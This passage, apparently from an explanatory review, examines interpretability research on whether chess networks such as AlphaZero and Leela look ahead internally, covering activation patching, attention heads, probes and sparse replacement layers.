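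- **Teachability.** They chose as a "student" the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it to copy the final network's policy on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
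- **Novelty.** They recorded the network's internal states for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if the states from AlphaZero's games consistently gave a better reconstruction of its weights. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

At these rates, 17 or 18 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. "Novel" here means only that the weights fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit human games. Schut and colleagues accept that any verbal description of such a concept will resemble ideas that players already have.

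One example shows how long these plans can be. White can develop a bishop to e3, a natural square, but AlphaZero first plays it to g5. This provokes Black into attacking the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, which weakens the position of Black's king. The bishop then retreats to e3. In one line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, starting on the ninth move, and stands better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

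### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part in the study: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without the concepts being named or explained. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

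| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants. They add that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players this strong, who look for unobvious ideas anyway. A control group that studied random AlphaZero lines would have helped test this explanation, but the grandmaster study didn't include one, although the student networks had such a comparison.

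The experiment provides little evidence about how the network chooses a move, even if the grandmasters learned exactly the intended concepts. They learned from lines that MCTS had found. The network helped guide that search and supplied the activations used to group the puzzles, but it did not have to produce any of the lines in a single forward pass.

### Why these concepts are not evidence of internal search

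The way Schut and colleagues collect their data limits what a dynamic concept can show about look-ahead. To get the internal state for a position five moves into a line, they run the network on that position, which MCTS has already reached. The comparison therefore shows that the network responds differently to good and bad future positions when it receives them as input, but not that its state for the *starting* position contains anything about them.

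A network that only evaluated positions could pass the same test. Positions along a good line tend to be better than positions along a bad one, so almost any feature that contributes to a sound evaluation, such as piece activity or king safety, will tend to be higher along the good line. AlphaZero's training makes this especially likely, because features that distinguish the lines search selects from the ones it rejects help the network predict both of its training targets. We would expect the network to learn these features even if it never searched internally, and they may be a product of the search used in training.

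*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) also compares pairs of lines, but uses Leela. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than the activations themselves. Poupart's autoencoder is *contrastive* because it learns from pairs of game trajectories. He argues that methods based on a single internal state cannot explain reasoning over several steps, and reports features that are meaningful for the agent's plans. His analysis is mostly qualitative, with extra checks for spurious correlations. Studying a sequence of states may well reveal what a plan is about, but as with AlphaZero, it does not show whether the first state already contained the plan.

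Probes for a single position have a different weakness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that probes detect correlations, not causes. A probe for mate threats might partly rely on signs that often accompany them, such as an exposed king with an enemy queen nearby. The controls that McGrath and colleagues ran don't rule this out, because they show only that the trained network has computed something useful for predicting mate threats, which could include king safety.

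The network may also represent a concept without using it. A likely example from McGrath and colleagues is *imbalance*, Stockfish's score for unequal combinations of pieces. Probes can read it from the early layers but not from the last shared layer, and it has almost no weight in predicting the value output. The network seems to compute something close to imbalance, either as a step toward computing something else or as a by-product, and then discard it.

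Changing the activations is a better test of whether the network uses a concept. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* reports an experiment with 100 puzzles for each strategic theme. The researchers moved the network's internal state slightly in the direction of a theme's concept and let the policy choose again. This could increase the number of puzzles it solved, and the gain was largest for the concepts that had done best in the earlier accuracy test. Those directions evidently influence the choice of move. But the experiment tested only static concepts with human labels, such as vacating a square for another piece, and not the dynamic concepts from the search tree.

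Newer work on other chess networks has the same gap. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies concept probes to the 270M ChessBench network's activations for the move it chose. That network receives a candidate move as part of its input, so a trace of the chosen move in its activations would not by itself be evidence of look-ahead.

Other researchers have tested what information a network uses, but only information about the current position and move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes two examples. Karvonen (2024) showed that a language model trained only on written chess moves represents the board and uses that representation in its calculations. Litman (2026) used ablation to study one attention head in a 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, and found that the head suppresses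 aimless knight moves. A network could do that by recognising an aimless move from the current position, without representing what comes after it.

Evidence for look-ahead must come from the network's state for the current position alone and concern a later move in the line the network is choosing. The probe that Jenner and colleagues trained to predict the third move from Leela's activations meets both conditions.

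## What shows that Leela uses future moves?

In difficult puzzles, Leela's choice of move depends on what the network stores about a square that no piece will reach until the third move. When Jenner and colleagues overwrote the numbers for that square, the right move lost most of its probability. They also found an attention head that carries information from that square to the target square of the present move, and trained a probe that identifies the later square with 92% accuracy. All these results come from about 22,500 puzzles, and the way the researchers selected them affects how widely the conclusions apply.

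### Puzzles that a weak network cannot solve

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead in some positions, not all. General principles are enough to choose a good move in many positions, so they looked for ones where such principles would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess generated automatically from human games. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the player's advantage, and the database gives a principal variation of at least three moves.

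To find the hard ones, they used Little Demon 2, a convolutional version of Leela with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 of the size of T82. They kept a puzzle only if it met these conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% to any of the player's own moves in the principal variation.
- Leela gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's first reply.

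The first condition makes the puzzle hard for a network, whereas Lichess rates its puzzles by how often people solve them. The second ensures that there is a known line to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be following a wrong line, but there are many of these and no easy way to tell which one. The third makes the reply obvious. If Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, so there would be no single 3rd move to find.

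Only 2.5% of the puzzles passed, mainly because Little Demon 2 could solve so many of the others. Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at puzzles by hand, and report that they did not tune them to the later results. But early results did influence the decision to filter. In his post about the work, Jenner recalls that the first experiments, on ordinary tactics puzzles, gave noisy results and often small effects. Discarding the puzzles that a weak network could solve immediately made the results cleaner. This is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but the effect sizes describe the selected puzzles, not Leela's chess in general.

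The selection also favours puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. Usually the player sacrifices a piece on that square and the opponent takes it, as in the running example, where White's knight goes to g6, a pawn captures it, and the rook gives checkmate from h4. For the 900,000 puzzles, these percentages imply that about 4.4% of those with a shared square passed the filter, compared with 0.8% of the others. Little Demon 2 probably misses sacrifices because they look bad when judged by the material left just after the capture.

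### Small changes that spoil the winning move

Jenner's team also needed an altered version of each position for activation patching. When they used a random different puzzle, many parts of the network seemed to matter. Small changes that affected the best move for a non-obvious reason worked much better, and they used the weak network to find such changes automatically.

For each puzzle, their program tries every change of three simple kinds: adding a pawn of either colour on an empty square, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. This typically gives a few hundred legal positions. The program then discards most of them:

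- Leela's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%, since otherwise the change has not spoiled it.
- Little Demon 2's log odds for that move must not fall by more than 0.2 (from 10% to 8.3%, for example). This excludes crude changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece would land.
- The position must not become much better for the player. A change that leaves the opponent's queen hanging also makes the old move wrong, but only because taking the queen is now better.

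The program then picks the remaining position in which Little Demon 2's move probabilities change least. The change in that position affects Leela greatly but barely affects the weak network.

In the running example, the altered square is h6, which is empty in the original position, so the change must be an added pawn. The pawn prevents none of the three moves, but it blocks the rook's check from h4. The 1st move is now bad only because the 3rd move would no longer give check.

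### Overwriting one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues patched each square after each layer in turn, and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell.

In the early layers, the altered square inevitably has the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the 1st move's target square (g6 in the example) has the largest effect. This is also unsurprising, because the policy output computes a move's score from its source and target squares. In the middle layers, the 3rd move's target square stands out, though nothing in the architecture makes that inevitable. In the example, this square is h4, which is empty in both positions.

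After layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. Suppose that Leela gives the move 50%, the lowest probability the filter allows. The log odds are then

log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

and the patch lowers them to −1.88. Converting back gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 1 / (1 + 6.55) = 0.13

so the probability falls from 50% to 13%. A move that began at 90% would fall to 58%.

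For comparison, Jenner and colleagues found the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the 3rd move's target, the altered square and the 1st move's target. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because the largest of about 61 effects will sometimes be high by chance or for reasons specific to the puzzle. If the 3rd move's target were just a generally important square, such as one near the enemy king, we would expect some other square to match its effect much more often.

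The altered positions do favour this result to some extent. The change has to spoil the winning move without much effect on the weak network's output. An obvious way is to spoil a later move in the combination, so the difference would naturally show up on that move's square. But the program chose the changes only by their effect on the two networks' outputs, not on Leela's internal state. For h4 to matter in the middle layers, attention must have moved information about the pawn from h6 to h4, where it affects what a rook could do. Leela could have stored that information elsewhere, or only on g6.

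The final version of the paper adds the same tests for the value output. They measure the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the right move, and the results are similar. Patching the later square also makes Leela less confident that the player is winning. The policy and value outputs share nearly all of the network, so this is not independent evidence.

### The opponent's missing move

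Patching shows no comparable effect for the squares of the 2nd move, although anyone calculating this combination would think about that move, Black's capture, before the rook move. In most of the puzzles, the 2nd move lands on the same square as the 1st, so patching cannot separate the two. In the other 17%, the 2nd move's target square is no more important than the rest of the board.

Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious to need much calculation, as the filter requires even Little Demon 2 to find it. Or the test may measure the wrong effect. If a patch made Leela overlook the opponent's best defence, the player's first move would look as good as before, or better, so its log odds would not fall. A more sensitive test might use a tempting move that fails to a single reply, and check whether hiding that reply makes Leela play the tempting move.

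There is some evidence that Leela's activations contain information about the opponent's moves. Cruz, in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square and also trained probes for the opponent's moves. The probes could predict those moves from Leela's activations, but when the opponent's move had a separate target square, patching that square had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles. Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but his team never studied it systematically.

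Leela could just as well represent the rook's coming move on its starting square, d4, as on its target square, h4. Jenner and colleagues find that Leela seems to store the important information mainly on target squares, for both the 1st and the 3rd move, and they have no firm explanation for this. Cruz found the same for starting squares after splitting the puzzles into finer groups.

### A head that carries information back from the 3rd move

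Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn to find out how information on h4 reaches the squares of the knight's move. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

Among the 4,096 weights in L12H12's table, the one that sets how much the 1st move's target draws on the 3rd move's target is often large. In 29.8% of the puzzles it is the largest in the whole table. In the example, this is the weight that lets g6 draw on h4. The head seems to carry information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. (The time here is the order of moves in the game. Within the network, the information moves forward through the layers as usual.)

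To test this, Jenner and colleagues set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. General damage to the network is unlikely to explain the drop, because the experiment changes only one of about 1.5 million attention weights.

L12H12's position in the network also fits. In the patching experiment, the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's target square matters more after layer 12, so L12H12 is where the change happens.

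Sandmann and colleagues followed the running example through the layers with their logit lens. From the middle layers up to layer 8, a rook move to c4, which attacks Black's queen, leads. It reaches 69.4% after layer 4. The knight sacrifice stays below 10% through layer 7 and takes the lead after layer 9 with only 14.7%. It first peaks at 53.1% after layer 12, where L12H12 acts, then falls to 33.2% and finishes at 70.7%. Because the sacrifice was already leading three layers before L12H12 acts, either some information about the combination arrives by another route, or another feature of the sacrifice raises its probability, such as the fact that it gives check.

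L12H12 is also less general than the average over all puzzles suggests. In most puzzles, removing the weight between the 3rd and 1st moves lowers the log odds by less than 1.5. Jenner and colleagues found that the overall result reversed in puzzles whose 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares, where removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing that one. They suggest that the head may do a different and less important job in these positions. All their other experiments gave qualitatively similar results whether or not the squares differed, though the effects were generally much weaker when they did.

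Cruz reproduced this difference. In three-move puzzles, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the player's next move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, so the running example, a sacrifice followed by mate, is the kind of puzzle in which this head matters most.

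When the 1st and 2nd moves share a target square, it is unclear which of them the head links to the 3rd move. If the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there, a link from h4 to g6 could connect the 3rd move to the 2nd instead of the 1st. Jenner and colleagues checked this in puzzles where the squares differ. Cutting the link from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's had even less effect than cutting the link to the 1st move's, so the 1st move's square is probably the one that matters. Both effects are small in these puzzles, so the evidence is modest.

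### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

Look-ahead should also involve working out what a later move would achieve. The evidence for this comes from heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves. In a "knight head", each square attends mainly to the squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues examined attention tables for random positions and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. These are spread fairly evenly through the network and make up more than a fifth of its heads.

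These heads are to be expected. Leela's input already includes, for each square, a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, and any chess network has to compute what the pieces on the board attack now. The heads are evidence of look-ahead only if they also help work out what a piece would do from a square it has not reached yet.

Suppose the 3rd move is a rook move from d4 to h4. In the rook heads only, Jenner and colleagues set to zero every attention weight through which other squares get information from h4, except the link between h4 and d4. They kept that link so that Leela could still evaluate the rook move itself. Without the others, Leela should no longer be able to compute what the rook would attack from h4. If the 3rd move was a knight or bishop move, they did the same in the knight or bishop heads.

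They ran this test only on puzzles with a principal variation of more than three moves, which excludes the running example. If the 3rd move is checkmate, there is little left to work out after it.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same kind of links had little effect in the heads for other pieces or when the square was chosen at random. The effect therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece. If the square were just generally important to the network, it isn't obvious why the type of piece that will land there would matter so much.

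The effect appears in far more puzzles than the effect of cutting the single weight in L12H12, but the experiment is much less precise. For a rook move, it removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in all, and some of these may have other uses. If a black rook guards h4, for example, the same heads might carry the information that a white piece could land there. This information would still concern a possible future move, but not what White's rook would do next. Jenner and colleagues accept that these heads probably serve many simpler purposes, and that heads that do not specialise in one piece probably also take part in look-ahead.

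### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

The probe tests whether the information on the later square identifies the 3rd move. The square of a single move is a simpler target than a whole future position, which was the team's first idea for what to read from the network. Reading whole positions proved difficult because the result depends on how the researcher encodes the position, and because it is unclear what the network should represent when several futures are plausible.

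The design copies the way L12H12 sets its weights. For each square *y*, the probe calculates the probability that the 3rd move will land there:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c ]

Here t₁ is the target square of the 1st move, which the researchers can take from Leela's policy output, and t₃ is the target square of the 3rd. h(y) is the list of 768 numbers that Leela stores for square *y* after a given layer. *U* and *V* are tables of learned weights, each of which reduces a list of 768 numbers to 32. The probe multiplies the shortened lists for t₁ and *y* pair by pair and adds up the products to score how well *y* goes with t₁. *c* is a learned constant. *Softmax* raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results for the 64 squares are probabilities that add up to 1.

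In the running example, t₁ is g6. The probe scores all 64 squares against g6 and is right if h4 gets the highest score. The probe is called *bilinear* because the score, apart from the constant, is linear in the numbers on each of the two squares. L12H12 calculates part of its attention the same way, with its own weights in place of *U* and *V*.

A second probe of the same form, with separate weights, predicts which square the piece will come from. It compares every square with t₃ instead of t₁. In training it receives the correct t₃, but in testing it uses the first probe's prediction.

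Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same probe reaches only 15%. (They often describe the 92% as accuracy in predicting the 3rd *move*, but the plotted result is for its target square.)

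Random guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time. The probe probably does better than that on the random network because the network still passes on some information about the board, and because the probe is given the square where the 1st move lands. Training accounts for the rest of the trained network's advantage over chance. With only about 49,000 weights, the probe can't have computed much of the answer itself.

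The 92% figure applies only to puzzles in which Leela finds the right moves and the opponent has one obvious reply. Without this filter, no probe could be expected to do as well, because the 3rd move would often depend on which reply the opponent chose. Sandmann and colleagues used the same criteria to obtain 23,601 solved puzzles, and their probe reached 90% accuracy. Their study is a useful check on the result, but it builds on Jenner's code and so might not reveal a mistake in that code.

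Jenner told Filan in episode 38.3 of the AXRP podcast that if the probe were the only evidence, he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about the mechanism. An obvious next test is to remove the information the probe found and see whether Leela plays worse. He said it often does, but random changes to the activations do similar damage. Inserting a different future move and making Leela choose the first move that prepares it would be more convincing, but his team had no such result.

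The case for look-ahead therefore also depends on the patching and ablation results. Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues could think of no other good explanation for such specific effects, but granted that it is hard to rule one out. One possible alternative is multi-move pattern recognition, which a commenter on his post proposed.

### How much of Leela's chess this explains

Some of the selected puzzles show no effect. Jenner told Filan that his team had looked at several of these and could explain each one, but that this shouldn't necessarily convince readers. In the others, the effect is often large, with the probability of the right move falling from 50% or 60% to about 10% or lower.

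Outside the selected puzzles, the evidence is only anecdotal. Jenner reports that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and notes that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. He guesses that some look-ahead always happens, because a network probably can't easily switch off part of its calculations, but that simpler rules are often enough to choose the move. If he is right, removing the look-ahead in those positions would change nothing. None of the published experiments tests this.

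The preprint called the results an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead, while the final version calls them "clear evidence". I think the later, more modest wording is right. There is strong evidence that Leela uses information about the 3rd move in sacrifices that lead to a forced win, weaker evidence for other combinations, and very little for quiet positions.

The experiments also show little about how Leela looks ahead. It might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might take each promising first move and work out the best continuation. Jenner told Filan that the results do not distinguish between the two. Lin and colleagues have since tried to trace the calculation in more detail by replacing the feed-forward and attention parts of a Leela network with simpler layers that use only a few features at a time. In a case study, they found pathways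 that correspond to recognisable tactical considerations and confirmed them by intervening on the network.

The main experiments did not test whether Leela compares different lines, but Jenner's team informally tried a few positions with two ways to start a winning attack. Interfering with only one left Leela's evaluation high, but interfering with both made it drop sharply, as if the network had computed that either was enough to win.

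## How far ahead does Leela look, and along how many lines?

Leela's network holds information about its own moves as far as the 7th in the best line, but the evidence is strong only for the 3rd move and some 5th moves. When two moves have similar probabilities, later moves from both lines can affect the choice between them. It is less clear whether the network compares the lines by their results, as a search would, because the last step of its policy output would produce much of the same evidence even without such a comparison.

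### Labelling puzzles by target square

The experiments on the 3rd move gave their clearest results when the opponent captured on the square where the 1st move landed. To separate these cases from others, Cruz's *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* labels each puzzle by where the pieces land. The 1st move's target square gets the number 1. Each later move repeats the number of its square if an earlier move landed there, and otherwise takes the next unused number. In the running example the pieces land on g6, g6 and h4, so the label is 112. If Black's best reply had landed on a third square, the label would be 123.

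Longer lines work the same way. Suppose White sacrifices a bishop by taking a pawn on h7, where the king captures it, then sacrifices a knight on g5, where Black's bishop captures it, and then moves the queen to h5. The targets are h7, h7, g5, g5 and h5, which gives 11223.

Cruz studied T82, the network Jenner's team had used, and reused their puzzles for lines of three and five moves. Seven-move lines needed a new set of about 2,200 puzzles with looser conditions. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious. Cruz reports patching results only for labels with at least 50 puzzles.

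### The 5th and 7th moves

Patching the 5th move's target square lowers the log odds of the right 1st move in most kinds of five-move puzzle. How much depends on how the last three moves of the line relate to each other:

| End of the line | What happens | Five-move example | Effect of patching the 5th move's square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAC | The opponent lands on the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
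| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player lands on the square the opponent has just moved to | 11233 | Barely visible |

In three-move puzzles, the 3rd move follows the same order, with the largest effect for 112, then 123, then 122. For the 7th move, the effects are small and the order holds only partly, since lines ending in AAC and ABC have about equal effects.

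The probe results are similar. In puzzles labelled 1123456, the probes' accuracy falls with each later move by the player. For the 7th move, they are only slightly more accurate than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

The paper's abstract describes the network as looking "up to seven moves ahead", but that count includes the move it is choosing now. The seventh move is the player's third turn after the present one. In ordinary chess terms, where one turn by each side together counts as a single move, the network looks about three moves ahead, though only faintly at the furthest point.

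The tests may account for part of the fading. For seven-move puzzles, Leela only had to favour the first three moves of the published line, so it might prefer a different 5th or 7th move from the one the probe was meant to predict. Patching could also miss later moves, because the altered position has to spoil the winning move but can do so anywhere in the line. If it usually spoils the 3rd move, the square of the 5th will seem unimportant even in puzzles where the network has worked out the 5th move.

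It is unclear how Leela represents the opponent's moves in lines this long. In puzzles labelled 12345, probes can read both sides' moves with high accuracy, which mostly peaks at layer 13, but the 4th move, the opponent's, is harder to read than the 5th, the player's own. A step-by-step calculation would have to settle the 4th move before reaching the 5th. The network may instead represent the player's own plan more directly than the opponent's replies, which would fit the lack of any clear patching effect for the opponent's moves.

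### Different heads for different lines

L12H12, the head that carries information from the 3rd move's square back to the 1st, matters mainly in puzzles labelled 112. In puzzles labelled 111, where all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. No single head has a strong effect in puzzles labelled 122 or 123.

In longer lines, L12H12 also carries information from later moves. In 11223, it links the 5th move's square to the 3rd move's and directly to the 1st move's, so information does not have to travel back one move at a time. In some seven-move puzzles, the head has a small role in linking the 7th move to the 1st.

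Cruz suggests that the head responds to the AAC pattern wherever it occurs, whether in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. This would be a more general mechanism than a separate rule for each depth. However, in 12334 the head mainly carries information from the 3rd move rather than the predicted 5th, and in 12344 its role is unclear.

Another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters mostly in five-move puzzles. It is more active when the line does not end in checkmate, and L12H12 is more active when it does. L13H3, one layer later, matters less. The look-ahead detected in these experiments therefore comes from several specialised components, each active in particular kinds of combination. Cruz accepts that the results cannot show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

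### Two candidate lines in one position

To see whether the network follows more than one line, Cruz looked for positions in which Leela was undecided. The search began with 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles and ended with 609, because each had to meet many conditions at once:

- The best line is three moves long and does not end in checkmate.
- Leela gives at least 30% to each of two 1st moves, one of which is the solution.
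- After either 1st move, Leela gives at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one 3rd move.
- The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines land on four different squares.
- The weak network misses the solution.

Line A is the published solution, and line B is the alternative. Cruz describes them as roughly equally good, but the database contains only puzzles with a single winning move. More precisely, Leela rates the two lines about equally, even though one of them is a mistake.

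The altered positions had to spoil both lines, so that copying one square's activations from them could damage either line separately. Patching the target square of B's 1st move consistently raised the odds of A's 1st move, and vice versa. Patching the square of B's *3rd* move often had the same effect. So damaging what the network stores about a later move in one line often pushes it towards the other. The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line. The published plots cover four combinations of labels, with between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

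This result is good evidence that later moves in both lines matter. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the policy output turns scores into probabilities that must add up to 100%. Suppose the two 1st moves have equal scores and therefore 50% each. If patching lowers B's score by 1.5 and leaves A's alone, A's probability becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = 1 / 1.22 = 0.82

A rises from 50% to 82%, although the network's calculation for A has not changed. Any damage to B would raise A's percentage, whether or not the network had weighed A against B. Measuring each move's score before the network converts it to a percentage would show whether the two calculations influence each other.

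The attention patterns suggest that Leela mostly keeps the two lines separate. When both lines have the AAC pattern, L12H12 links each 3rd move to its own 1st move, with no significant links between the lines. But in positions that Cruz composed by hand, where either of two 1st moves leads to checkmate on the 3rd, the head also linked the 3rd move of one line to the 1st move of the other. Cruz found no such positions in the Lichess database and wondered whether Leela's training had included any. However, a database that admits only puzzles with one winning move would exclude such positions even if they were common.

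L12H12 also tends to follow the published solution even when Leela ranks a different move higher, so its attention is evidently not just a by-product of Leela's final choice.

### Is this search?

Cruz's experiment shows look-ahead along two lines, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. It does not show that the result of each line sets the score of its first move, as it would in a search. A later move could raise that score either because it leads to a won position or because the pair of moves belongs to a familiar type of combination. The puzzles also have one obvious reply in each line, so they cannot test whether the network checks several defences and assumes the strongest, as minimax does.

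The informal test by Jenner's team comes closer. Leela's evaluation dropped only after they interfered with both winning attacks, which fits a rule that takes the better of two results. This pattern cannot come from the conversion to probabilities, because the value output does not divide a fixed total among the moves. But Jenner told Filan they had tried this on only a few puzzles and saw no easy way to find many more automatically. He also said they would ideally have found a clear search tree in the network, but had settled for the broader claim that it represents and uses future moves.

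### Tracing each candidate move through BT4

Patching tests squares and heads that the researcher chooses. Lin and colleagues instead tried to break the whole calculation of BT4, the newer Leela network, into small parts and find the ones that support each candidate move. BT4 has 15 layers, like T82, but represents each square with 1,024 numbers and has 32 heads per layer.

Individual numbers inside a network seldom have one clear meaning. Lin and colleagues therefore trained *sparse replacement layers*, which imitate each part of the network using only a few features at a time. For a feed-forward part, the replacement calculates

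z = Top-30(W·x + b), then output ≈ D·z + d

Here *x* is the list of numbers for one square. *W* and *b* turn it into strengths for 16,384 features, and "Top-30" keeps the 30 strongest and sets the rest to zero. *D* and *d* convert those 30 back into an output. The replacement for an attention part works similarly, except that each feature brings a single number to a square from other squares, so researchers can see where the information came from.

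Many of the features correspond to things a chess player would recognise, such as an enemy knight, the squares a bishop controls, or a square on which the queen could give checkmate. Three players scored how consistently each feature responded to one kind of situation, from 1 to 5. Feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original neurons.

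Lin and colleagues next build a *reasoning pathway* for a candidate move. They remove each active feature in turn and record how the move's probability changes. In the case studies, they keep the 200 features with the largest effects. They then connect an earlier feature to a later one if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10%. The resulting map shows what influences the move. Despite its name, it need not be a chain of reasoning, because a network that relied on stored patterns would also have such maps.

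One pathway comes from the running example, in which BT4 chooses the knight move to g6. A group of features for rook attacks is active on h4, where the rook will give checkmate, and an attention feature in layer 14 passes this information to g6. Jenner's team found the same link in T82, a different network, using a different method, though the BT4 evidence comes from a single position. The pathway also includes a feature for Black's pawn on h7 guarding g6. That pawn will capture the knight on the 2nd move, so the feature may help BT4 take the reply into account, but it could equally just represent the current position.

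The replacements have errors of up to 30% of the size of the original output, and in some layers they reproduce as little as about 60% of its variation. A pathway may therefore leave out important parts of the calculation.

### A checkmate that BT4 underrates

In the main case study of Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 cannot recapture because a knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 nevertheless gives slightly more probability to taking the knight with a pawn, and nearly as much to a queen capture on d7.

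Parts of the pathway for the checkmate make chess sense. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Blocking those links lowers the checkmate's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice the features' contribution lowers it to 0.7%, but this both removes information and pushes the network's state in the opposite direction. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends and is active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied it to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

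The surprise was White's own pawn on g2, which has no role in the checkmate. Taking it off the board, or removing the feature that detects it, made BT4 choose the checkmate with over 90% probability:

| White's move | Original position | Without the pawn on g2 | With the pawn's feature removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% (score 2.04) | 91.7% (3.59) | 90.6% (3.53) |
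| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% (2.26) | 0.26% (−2.29) | 1.20% (−0.79) |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% (1.95) | 0.61% (−1.42) | 0.28% (−2.24) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalues the pawn's defensive role in protecting the queen on h3 and sheltering the king. Because both pieces seem safe, BT4 leans towards a more conservative continuation and becomes less sensitive to the immediate win. As evidence, they show that removing the pawn's feature weakens a later feature by 37%. This later feature concerns queen exchanges and tends to be stronger when the player's queen is protected.

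The pawn clearly matters, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. Directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised the checkmate's probability by 3.6 points, and making g7 appear exposed to a rook attack lowered the pawn capture's probability by 3.2 points. Both effects are small compared with a change of more than 60 points.

Most of the change came from the rival moves. The fall in their scores when the pawn was removed would alone have raised the checkmate to about 74%. Some of that fall may be sound judgement, since the queen on h3 loses a defender without a pawn on g2, and moves that leave it there become riskier.

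A search that compared lines by their results would give checkmate the highest possible value, regardless of the queen's safety. BT4 scored the checkmate below winning a knight, so at least in this position it was not choosing by the results of the lines, even though the checkmate took only one move.

### Do separate pathways amount to comparing lines?

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the pathways of the network's top two moves have in common. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in either:

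| Positions | Overlap between the top two moves | Roughly how many of each 100 features are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (probabilities at least 80 points apart) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Undecided (at most 20 points apart) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The pathways also have little effect on each other. In confident positions, removing a feature changes later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but features in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues take these results as evidence that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

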